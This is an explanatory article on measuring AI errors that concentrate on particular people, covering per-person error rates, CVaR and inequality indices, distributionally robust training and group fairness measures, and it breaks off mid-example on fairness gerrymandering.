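# Measuring AI errors that fall on particular people

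## How an average error rate can hide harm to particular people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make statements about named people and help institutions decide whom to hire, lend to or investigate. Developers and researchers usually measure how often these outputs are wrong with an average error rate, which is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number tested, regardless of whom they concern. The same number of errors gives the same rate whether they are spread evenly across everyone or repeatedly affect a few people. Harm is concentrated when it falls mostly on a few people because errors repeat, are severe, or both, and measuring it requires more than an average.

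Much of the evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text in reply to a question. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Researchers use benchmarks to count hallucinations, among other things. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. A benchmark for mathematical reasoning might use a set of school word problems as the task and, as the metric, whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Developers publish benchmark results in system cards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work on their safety.

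### Two systems with the same average

Suppose testers ask two systems 100 questions about each of 1,000 people, and each system gets 1,000 of its 100,000 answers wrong, for an average error rate of 1%. System A gets one answer wrong about each person, while System B gets every answer wrong about ten people and none wrong about the other 990. The per-person error rate, which is the share of outputs about one person that are wrong, is 1% for everyone under System A, but under System B it is 100% for ten people and zero for the rest.

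A test that asked one randomly chosen question about each person would miss this difference, because System B would produce exactly ten wrong answers and System A about ten. With two questions per person, the difference would start to show, since System A can't give two wrong answers about the same person. But testers would see this only if they grouped the results by person, which they don't need to do if they report only a total.

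Criminologists describe this problem using incidence, prevalence and concentration. Ignatans and Pease, in *Crime Concentrations*, imagine a town of 1,000 people that suffers 200 crimes in a year, all against the same 100 residents. Incidence, the number of crimes per resident, is 0.2. Prevalence, the share of residents who suffer any crime, is 0.1. Concentration, the number of crimes per victim, is 2. Incidence is prevalence times concentration, so towns where crime is spread very differently can have the same incidence. Systems A and B both have an incidence of one wrong answer per person, but System A gives everyone one wrong answer (prevalence 1, concentration 1), while System B gives 1% of people 100 wrong answers each (prevalence 0.01, concentration 100).

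Real crime is closer to System B. In the survey data for England and Wales that Ignatans and Pease plot, 80% of respondents suffered no property crime in a year, while the most victimised 1% suffered about five each. As crime fell over the years, the most victimised people suffered a growing share of it. AI errors may not follow the same pattern, but the example shows that a falling average does not always mean a fairer spread.

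### Claims, responses, people and groups

So far this section has counted errors by answer, but the choice of unit is less obvious with language models because a single response can contain a dozen assertions. One option is to count errors by claim, which *JointCQ* (2025) defines as a statement that explicitly presents verifiable facts. A checker then labels each claim correct, hallucinated or unverifiable. Another is to count whole responses, treating a response as wrong if anything in it is wrong. The remaining options are to count the people affected by errors, or to count errors within groups of people.

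The table applies each unit to the two systems under three assumptions: every answer is one claim, the claims about each person are spread across ten responses of ten claims each, and System B's ten unlucky people all belong to one group of 50.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, as a share of all claims | 1% | 1% |
| Responses with at least one wrong claim | 10% | 1% |
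| People with at least one wrong claim about them | 100% | 1% |
| Error rate for the group of 50 | 1% | 20% |
| Error rate for the worst-affected person | 1% | 100% |

Counting responses makes System B look ten times better than System A, and counting the people affected makes it look a hundred times better. Neither measure shows how badly an affected person fares. The group figure reveals the problem only because the ten affected people happen to be in the same group. If the testers had divided the 1,000 people into ten groups of 100, with one of the ten in each, the figure for every group would have been 1%.

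Real models can also change rank depending on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares several of the company's models both ways. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were incorrect than GPT-4o's (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of its responses contained a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). Response length may explain part of the reversal, since o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8). The two measures are not fully comparable, because the response figure counts only major errors.

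OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a starker example, from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to the new model's tendency to make more claims per response. The per-claim figure is useful to a developer checking whether the model has become more reliable sentence by sentence, but someone reading one paragraph about a neighbour cares whether any of it is wrong.

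If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a response of n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per claim, that is 9.6% for ten claims and 18% for twenty. But independence is a poor assumption. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of small open models, 60.4% of answers contained a false claim, and about half the claims in those answers were false on average, so very roughly 30% of all claims were false. If the same share of false claims were spread randomly across answers of, say, five claims each, 83% of answers would contain at least one. Errors cluster within responses, which raises the question of whether they also cluster on particular people.

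The unit to count sometimes depends on the material. *HalluHard* (2026) counts claims in law, medicine and research questions but whole responses in computer programming, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the context. It also checks a fixed number of randomly chosen claims per response, because a model can raise its accuracy by making fewer and vaguer claims.

The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of unit. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts the share of prisoners who are innocent with the share of innocent people who are in prison. In a city with 100 prisoners, 20 of them innocent, and 100,000 innocent people including those 20, both shares count the same 20 people, but the first is 20%, which looks scandalous, and the second is 0.02%, which looks negligible.

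### Severity, repetition and who is affected

The most obvious thing an average error rate hides is severity. A wrong birth year and an invented criminal conviction each count as one error, but only the conviction is severe, meaning that it could seriously damage the person it concerns. Chatbots have produced such accusations, and some have ended up in court. Evaluators can report severity alongside frequency. For models that read images, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how often a model hallucinates and scores how strongly it does so on a five-level scale. A second model assigns the score from the prompt and the response alone, and higher levels mean a more richly specified fabrication, not more damage. A detailed description of a street sign that isn't there would score high but hurt nobody, while a curt, false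 "yes" when asked whether someone has been in prison could make that person lose a job.

An average error rate hides repetition because it counts each error separately, without linking errors about the same person. Even careful surveys can lose this information. Ignatans and Pease describe how the Crime Survey for England and Wales capped a series of similar crimes by the same perpetrator at five, so a woman who reported fifty assaults in a year appeared in the published data with five. A benchmark that removed near-duplicate questions about the same person would similarly undercount System B's ten errors. Some developers have begun to measure a narrower kind of repetition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether the model makes any error at all and whether it reproduces the specific error that a user had flagged in an earlier model's answer. Astra was significantly less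 likely than its predecessor to reproduce a flagged error, but the test does not add up the errors about any one person.

Finally, an average error rate hides who is affected, which can differ between systems with equal accuracy and equally severe mistakes. In an experiment in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), two settings had nearly identical error rates but differed considerably in the number of people whom every system failed.

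An AI system can affect people in several ways. A language model's output may be about someone who never used it, a user may rely on what it produces, and an institution may use a system to judge people, as when a lender scores applicants. A user at least sees the answer and can doubt it, while the person described may never learn that it exists. Raman, Chabot and Popken observe in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* that misinformation harms everyone who encounters it, but particularly the individual or group it portrays negatively. They recommend that evaluators assess the severity of a harm separately from its likelihood, how many and which people it reaches, and whether anyone can put it right afterwards.

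Testing one of these relationships does not replace testing another. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, breaks down hallucination rates by topic, such as law, tax and current events. It also includes a fairness test in which users introduce themselves with typically male or female names and a grader looks for harmful stereotypes in the replies. The names in that test belong to the users, and neither result gives an error rate for the people the model describes.

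### The assumptions behind a single score

Evaluations often end in one number. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or error rate, 31 reported statistical significance and 26 gave error bars. Papers rarely broke results down, and fairness analyses were absent. Similar habits have persisted. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which marks an answer either right or wrong, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

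Hutchinson and colleagues trace the practice to a difference in purpose. A researcher who has invented a learning method wants to know whether it generalises better than older ones, and average accuracy on unseen data is a sensible test of that. A developer deciding whether to release a product needs to know what will happen to the people around it. Accuracy answers the developer's question only under six assumptions, each of which discards something:

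- *Consequentialism*: only the direct consequences of using the model matter, not how anyone built it or what duties its makers owe.
- *Abstractability from context*: the surrounding world reduces to inputs X and correct answers Y.
- *Input myopia*: once the model has turned X into a prediction Ŷ, evaluators can ignore X.
- *Quantifiability*: the effect on each individual is a single number, and the numbers for different individuals share a scale, so that evaluators may average them.
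- *Equivalent failures*: a prediction is worth 1 if it matches the correct answer and 0 if it does not.
- *Test data validity*: performance on the test data is a good estimate of performance in use.

Together they reduce "understand the model in its surroundings" to the probability that a prediction matches the answer key. For questions about people, input myopia discards the information about whom each question concerns. The name is in the question, so a score that depends only on predictions and correct answers cannot be broken down by name afterwards.

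Quantifiability has an individual part, which puts a false accusation and a wrong job title on one scale, and a collective part, which allows one person's harm to be offset by another person's benefit. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a fairness paper that measures the harm of detention "in units of crime prevented". The detained person bears the harm and other people receive the benefit, but the formula combines the two in a single total. In the same way, System B's perfect descriptions of 990 people offset its completely wrong descriptions of ten.

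Whether that is acceptable depends on how harm grows with repetition. If k wrong answers do f(k) harm to one person, System A causes a total harm of 1,000 × f(1) and System B causes 10 × f(100). These are equal only if a hundred errors about one person are a hundred times as bad as one. If repeated falsehoods reinforce each other, as when an employer checks three times and finds the same false report of a crime each time, System B is worse. If the first falsehood does nearly all the damage, System A is worse, because it harms a thousand people rather than ten. The average error rate cannot show which of these is true, and using it to compare harm assumes that every error adds the same amount.

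Even with an accurate f, evaluators would still have to decide whether to add up the results. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm formally in terms of causes and utilities, and shows that summing each individual's expected harm over a population can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. Hutchinson and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid aggregating unlike quantities and to consider rules that give extra weight to the people with the worst outcomes. The most extreme of these rules is maximin, which ranks systems by the outcome for the worst-off person.

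### What averages do well

Maximin can also favor a system that makes far more errors, which is a strong argument for averages. Suppose System C gives 99 wrong answers out of 100 about each of the 1,000 people. Maximin prefers System C to System B because its worst-off person fares slightly better than System B's, even though System C makes 99,000 errors and System B makes 1,000. Nobody should deploy System C. When every error does equal damage wherever it falls, the average error rate is proportional to total harm.

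Averages are also easy to compute, since testers don't need to record whom each question concerned, and they put any two systems on one scale. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) criticises the reliance on aggregate measures because they predict behaviour poorly outside the benchmark, but it accepts that they make machine learning look straightforward to evaluate and allow comparison between models. A single score can also account for fairness. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues formally that people who care about both accuracy and fairness have good reason to value an algorithm by a weighted sum of the two. This argument supports using a single score, but not one based on accuracy alone, so testers would still have to measure fairness.

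The other usual argument for averages is that they are stable, but this argument is weaker when errors are concentrated on a few people. Suppose testers draw 100 of the 1,000 people at random and ask all 100 questions about each. If they treat the 10,000 answers as independent, they would report a 1% error rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is steady for System A. For System B, the true standard error is about nine times larger, because the result depends on how many of the ten people are in the sample. Roughly 35% of samples would include none of them, and the testers would report an error rate of zero. Repeating the test on the same 100 people in one of those samples would give zero every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reliably produce the same score while leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover.

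## The mathematics of measuring the worst outcomes

Testers who group their results by person get an error rate for each person, and they need a summary of these rates that reflects the worst cases. The mean doesn't, because it is 1% both for System A, which spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 people, and for System B, whose errors all concern ten of them. Statistics, finance and economics offer several alternatives, which rank the two systems differently.

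### Maximum, quantile and CVaR

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the error rates for n people. Three summaries describe the upper end of the list:

- *Maximum*: the largest Zᵢ.
- *Quantile* at level p: the smallest value v such that at least a share p of people have Zᵢ ≤ v. At p = 0.99 this is the 99th percentile.
- *CVaR* (conditional value at risk) for a share s: the mean of Zᵢ over the worst-off share s of people. With 1,000 people and s = 1%, it is the mean of the ten highest rates.

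The table also includes System C from the previous section, which gets 99 answers in 100 wrong about everyone.

| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Maximum | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of people | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of people | 1% | 20% | 99% |

A tester who ranked the systems by their 99th percentile would choose System B. It makes no errors about 990 people, exactly 99% of them, so the percentile falls on the last person with no errors. At the 99.1th percentile, the figure would jump from 0% to 100%. A quantile marks where the tail begins but doesn't show how bad the outcomes get beyond that point, whereas CVaR averages over everyone in the tail. Ranking by the maximum puts System C ahead of System B, which CVaR can also avoid if the tail includes a large enough share of people.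 At 5%, System B scores far better than System C.

The textbook formula for CVaR needs some care here. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, give it as the expected value of Z among cases where Z exceeds the quantile, and note that they are glossing over distributions in which many cases share one value. Per-person error rates are like that, since most people may have no errors at all. For System B's worst 5%, the quantile is 0% and only ten people exceed it, so the formula gives 100% instead of 20%. Changing "exceeds" to "is at least" brings in all 1,000 people and gives 1%. Sorting the list and averaging the top 50 gives the right answer, as does a second formula that Williamson and Menon use:

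CVaRₛ(Z) = the minimum over ρ of { ρ + (1/s) × mean of max(Zᵢ − ρ, 0) }

For System B at s = 5%, the minimum is at ρ = 0 and equals 20 × 1% = 20%. Many papers label CVaR by the level 1 − s, so "CVaR at 95%" means the average over the worst 5%.

Williamson and Menon also list seven axioms that a measure of unfairness across groups should satisfy, and CVaR satisfies them all. Two of them show what is wrong with quantiles. Under *aversity*, the measure must exceed the mean unless everyone fares the same, but System B's 99th percentile of 0% is below its mean of 1%. Under *convexity*, splitting the data into parts must not make the risk disappear. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about crimes and about jobs, and a system gets every crime question wrong about ten people and every job question wrong about ten others. The 99th percentile is 0% for each topic separately, so a developer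 who reported percentiles only by topic would show no tail. When the topics are pooled, each of these 20 people has an error rate of 50%, so the 99th percentile is 50%.

None of these formulas requires Z to be an error rate. Testers could count an invented conviction as 100 points and a wrong birth year as one, add up the points for each person, and take the CVaR of the totals. Choosing the points would be a judgement, as is the usual practice of counting each mistake as one error.

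### Inequality indices

The maximum, quantile and CVaR measure how badly the worst-off people fare. An inequality index measures how unevenly outcomes are spread over everyone. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed a family of indices that economists use for incomes. An evaluator first gives each person a benefit bᵢ, with mean μ, and then computes the generalised entropy:

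E(α) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The constant α can take any value except 0 and 1. At α = 2, which Speicher and colleagues use in their experiments, the index is half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. The index is zero when everyone receives the same benefit, and it falls whenever some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order.

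In one of their examples, two classifiers decide whether ten people receive something desirable, such as a loan. Each person's benefit is 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved acceptance and 0 for an undeserved rejection. One classifier makes four mistakes and scores 0.2, and the other makes six and scores 0.3.

The comparison between Systems A and B depends heavily on how the benefit is defined. If bᵢ is the number of wrong answers about a person, System A scores 0 and System B scores 49.5. If bᵢ is the number of correct answers, System A still scores 0 but System B scores only 0.005, because 990 people have 100 correct answers and the ten people with none barely affect the spread relative to the mean. Reporting either figure without defining the benefit would be almost meaningless. System C scores 0 under both definitions because it treats everyone equally badly, so an inequality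 index has to appear beside the average error rate.

Its main advantage is that it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. If System B's ten people all belong to one group of 50, the 49.5 divides into 9.5 between that group and everyone else and 40 within the group. If the ten are spread evenly over ten groups of 100, the between-group part is zero and all 49.5 is within groups. Speicher and colleagues proved that minimising only the between-group part can increase inequality within groups so much that the total rises.

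### Training a model against its worst outcomes

A developer who can measure the worst outcomes can also train a model to improve them. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its average loss, a number for how far each prediction is from the correct answer. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead lowers the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data:

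minimise over θ the maximum over Q of the expected loss under Q

Q ranges over a set of permitted reweightings. Training alternates between shifting weight towards the examples or groups with the highest losses, as far as the set permits, and adjusting θ to lower the weighted loss. As the model improves on those examples, the weight moves to whichever ones now have the highest losses.

The set of permitted weights determines which outcomes count as the worst. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) writes CVaR as such a maximum, in which no weight may exceed 1/s times its original value. With 1,000 people and s = 5%, each person starts with 0.1% of the weight and can receive at most 2%, so the least favourable choice puts all the weight on the 50 worst-off people. In System B, ten people have an error rate of 100%, and at 2% of the weight each, they again give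 a CVaR of 20%.

CVaR is also useful when nobody knows which groups matter. No group of 50 people can have a higher average error rate than the 50 worst-off people, so CVaR for the worst 5% is an upper limit on the error rate of every group that makes up at least 5% of the population. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) relied on a similar guarantee in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They considered products such as speech recognisers, which developers retrain on data from users. People tend to leave when a product serves them badly, so the next version is trained on less of their data and serves them even worse.

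A method based on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group. It ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold η, squares the excess loss of the others, and searches for the best η. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training started out accurate for both, but in most runs one group shrank and the model's accuracy on it fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

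Hashimoto and colleagues also trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets from one of the two sets and rated the system, and the researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85, with slight losses for the majority. The crowdworkers stood in for speakers of each dialect, so this is weaker evidence than a trial with real users. The researchers considered the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it treats as worst off may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination.

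Williamson and Menon trained directly on CVaR over groups. This lowers the losses only of groups whose average loss reaches a threshold ρ. If each example is its own group, the objective becomes the mean of the k largest individual losses, which is a per-person tail measure when there is one example per person. On synthetic data and a census dataset with gender as the sensitive attribute, focusing on a smaller, worse-off share reduced both unfairness and accuracy.

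*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied DRO to large neural networks, using groups labelled in advance. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight.

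They tested it on three tasks. In Waterbirds, the model predicts whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds against land. In CelebA, the model predicts the hair colour of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

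| Training method | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group | MultiNLI: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 82.5% / 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the worst group, so DRO had almost no losses left to reweight. DRO helped once the researchers stopped training early or penalised large parameters, both of which kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly. The gain did not come from early stopping alone, since ordinary training with early stopping did far worse than DRO with early stopping, reaching only 25.0% accuracy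 for the worst group on CelebA.

A model trained in the ordinary way on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 99.9% on the training images and 41.1% on new images. A developer who corrects the errors that particular people reported, then tests the model on the same people, could get a similarly misleading result.

### What later work found

Later experiments were less encouraging, especially without labelled groups. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst of four demographic groups, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. They then repeatedly trained an ordinary model and deleted the examples it fitted worst, removing 1,000 of 5,049 in total. DRO became accurate and stable on the cleaned data. When they flipped 20% of the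 labels in that data, DRO deteriorated badly while ordinary training hardly changed.

An example with a wrong label has a high loss, so DRO gives it a large weight. To remedy this, Zhai and colleagues proposed DORO, which discards a small fraction of the highest losses at each step and applies DRO to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) found the same instability with a gentler form of DRO, and filtering out outliers helped there too. *Contextures* (2025), which covers the DORO work, concludes more broadly that reweighting and DRO may not beat ordinary training at all without strong regularisation or a different loss function, and that it is questionable whether the many DRO methods of the past decade improve performance when the data change.

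The mathematics is still developing. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) studies systems with several groups and several kinds of loss. In these systems, the risks of the parts do not add up to the risk of the whole, as averages would. DRO's failures occur in training, so they do not show that CVaR is a poor way to describe a finished model.

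### Tail scores for language models

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR as the main score for eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, each given 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models, two of them also among the eleven, rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Their ratings gave each response a harm score hᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of these four problems. *SHARP* combines the four scores into H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄), which rises if any of them rises, and converts H to a "log-risk" of −log(1 − H). An H of 0.5 becomes about 0.7, and an H of 0.99 becomes about 4.6. The CVaR at 95% is the average log-risk of a model's worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them.

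Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest CVaR, 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B the highest, 8.40. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower CVaR (3.50 against 3.78). Otherwise, the two measures rank the eleven models in the same order. Any two models whose CVaRs differ more than twofold also have means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8, so the results do not support Abhishek and colleagues' own claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails.

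The scores also depend on the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three judges and had the best result. However, the judges did not know which model had written each response, and the ranking changed little when the researchers removed judges. A refusal can also earn a low harm score without helping anyone.

For errors about particular people, the bigger limitation is that SHARP measures the tail over prompts rather than people. Suppose testers calculated CVaR separately for System A and System B over each system's 100,000 answers, scoring wrong answers 1 and right answers 0. Each system has 1,000 wrong answers, so the worst 1% of its answers are all wrong and it scores 100%. The difference between the systems appears only if the testers add up each person's errors before looking at the tail.

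HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, measures the worst of a model's repeated answers to the same question. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, it contains 5,000 health conversations and scores answers with criteria written by physicians, 262 of whom, from 60 countries, helped develop it. OpenAI reports average scores of 59.8% for o3 and 32.0% for GPT-4o. For the worst-case measure, each model answered the same question 16 times, according to TechRound, a technology news site. The survey reports that worst-case performance drops by a third, which would reduce a score of 60% to 40%.

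*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) spells out the calculation for a similar score. Its testers chose 60 cases, had a model answer each one ten times, drew k of the ten scores at random, kept the lowest, and averaged these lowest scores over the 60 cases:

Worst@k = (1/M) × Σⱼ (lowest of k scores for case j), with M = 60

Worst-of-k is good at finding occasional failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, a single test will usually miss the problem, but 16 attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. A patient who asks once faces a 5% risk, so the score describes reliability over many uses rather than a typical person's risk.

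This measure is much less informative about the kind of error System B makes. If a chatbot calls the same man a murderer every time, his worst answer in 16 is no worse than his average one, so the gap between the two scores is zero. The final step also averages over cases, so ten people with consistently terrible answers barely change the result when 990 others get good ones, as in an ordinary average.

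### Noise, labelling mistakes and the choice of cut-off

Tail measures use only part of the data, so they are noisier than averages. They can also show a tail where none exists. Suppose testers ask ten of the 100 questions about each person. Under System A, those ten will happen to include the question the system gets wrong for about 100 people, and each of them will have a measured error rate of 10%. The CVaR for the worst 1% will then be 10%, ten times its true value. Under System B, it will correctly be 100%. Testers can check whether a tail is real by asking new questions about the people with the worst results. System A would make no further errors about them, while System B would get everything wrong again.

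Statistical methods can also limit the noise. SHARP redrew its prompts at random 10,000 times and could reliably separate 80% of pairs of models, so it recommends sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them one by one. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) calculates bounds on CVaR from a limited sample, which lets a developer report a ceiling that holds with a stated probability. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) analyses how far the sample value of generalised entropy can differ from the true value.

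CVaR also needs less data than the maximum. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) proved in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that a reliable test for the largest gap between any group and the average needs a number of samples proportional to the number of groups. A test based on CVaR needs at most a number proportional to the square root of the number of groups. If each of 1,000 people counts as a group, that replaces a factor of 1,000 with one of about 32. If testers can choose whom to sample and can obtain two samples from any group, the number needed no longer depends on the number of groups. However, the CVaR test tolerates a small share of badly served groups. It also establishes only that a disparity exists, so it would not identify a particular man whom a chatbot defames.

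Labelling mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose the answer key for one of System A's 1,000 people actually describes someone else with the same name, so every answer about that person counts as wrong. The average error rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the CVaR for the worst 1% rises from 1% to 10.9% and the maximum from 1% to 100%. DORO's remedy of discarding the highest losses is sensible in training but dangerous in measurement. It would fix this mistake, but it would also delete the ten people whom System B harms and give that system a perfect score. Hashimoto and colleagues had already warned that outliers can look just like a minority group. A better remedy is to check the worst cases by hand, which for the worst 1% means reviewing 1,000 answers instead of 100,000.

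The choice of cut-off can change the result a lot. System B's CVaR is 100% for the worst 1% of people, 20% for the worst 5% and 10% for the worst 10%, so a developer could make the system look ten times better by reporting the worst 10% instead of the worst 1%. SHARP's rankings stayed highly stable at cut-offs of 90%, 95% and 97.5%, but this is weak reassurance because ranking its models by their mean gave almost the same order.

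Averages depend on arbitrary choices as well. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, gives average HealthBench scores after deducting points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones. On the benchmark's harder questions, this adjustment changed whether KMed-31B scored above or below GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.

With CVaR, the choice of share at least has a clear meaning. Williamson and Menon point out that narrowing the share leads to the maximum, which follows the philosopher John Rawls in judging by the worst-off group. Widening it to everyone gives the average, which they associate with the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer. Testers can fix the share before they see any results, or avoid choosing by publishing CVaR at every share from one person to the whole population. For System A, that curve is flat at 1%. For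 System B, it stays at 100% up to the worst 1% of people and then falls to 1% at the whole population, so a reader can see both how badly the worst-off people fare and how many of them there are.

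## Subgroup error rates in theory and what they miss

Calculating CVaR over people requires an error rate for each person, but many systems make only one decision about each person. A lender, for example, learns only once whether a borrower repays. Most research on algorithmic fairness therefore compares groups, such as men and women. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group. Researchers disagree about which figures should be equal across groups. A group's error rate is also an average, so it can hide errors concentrated on particular people, as an overall error rate can.

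### The main group measures

Suppose a lender's system labels 1,000 applicants from each of two groups as high or low risk. The table compares the labels with what would happen if everyone received a loan.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 400 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 600, of whom 360 would default | 200, of whom 120 would default |
| Labelled low risk | 400, of whom 40 would default | 800, of whom 80 would default |
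| Default rate, high-risk / low-risk label | 60% / 10% | 60% / 10% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 28% | 16% |

Four measures are common:

- *Equal error rates*: the false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in every group. Here, the false positive rate is the share of people who would repay whom the system labels high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people who would default whom it labels low risk. The system fails on both.
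- *Calibration within groups*: a label or score means the same thing in every group. The system passes, because 60% of people with a high-risk label would default in either group.
- *Statistical parity*: each label is equally common in every group. The system fails, since it labels 60% of Group 1 high risk but only 20% of Group 2.
- *Worst-group error*: the error rate of the group for which the system performs worst, which is 28% here. This measure doesn't require equality. The developer just tries to make it as low as possible.

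The same measures apply to statements about people. If testers ask a chatbot whether named people have criminal convictions, the false positive rate is the share of people without convictions whom the chatbot describes as convicted.

### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that calibration and a general form of equal error rates can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who would default. For systems that give scores, this form of equal error rates requires the average score among people who would repay to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score among people who would default.

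If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate b. It follows that (1 − b)x + by = b, or:

x = (1 − y) × b/(1 − b)

The fraction b/(1 − b) is 2/3 in Group 1 and 1/4 in Group 2, so the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0. The system would then have to predict perfectly, giving a score of 1 to everyone who would default and 0 to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can even approximately satisfy all the conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

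The theorem explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants higher risk more often than white defendants. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true, and philosophers still disagree about which matters for fairness. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi cite Brian Hedden's arguments that fairness does not require equal error rates and Deborah Hellman's argument that equal error rates matter morally.

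*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defends calibration with an example. A year in advance, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts were about as good as they could have been, yet the sunny days in A had been given an 80% chance of rain and those in B only 20%. Nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance, so the difference isn't evidence of bias. This defence is weaker for statements about the past, such as whether someone has a criminal conviction, because the facts are already settled and false accusations can't be explained by an unpredictable future.

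### Fairness gerrymandering

A system can also have equal error rates for every group that testers check but very unequal ones where those groups overlap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) calls this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Suppose a background-check system screens 10,000 engineers with no criminal convictions and wrongly reports convictions for 1,000 of them. A tenth of the engineers are women and a tenth belong to ethnic group B.

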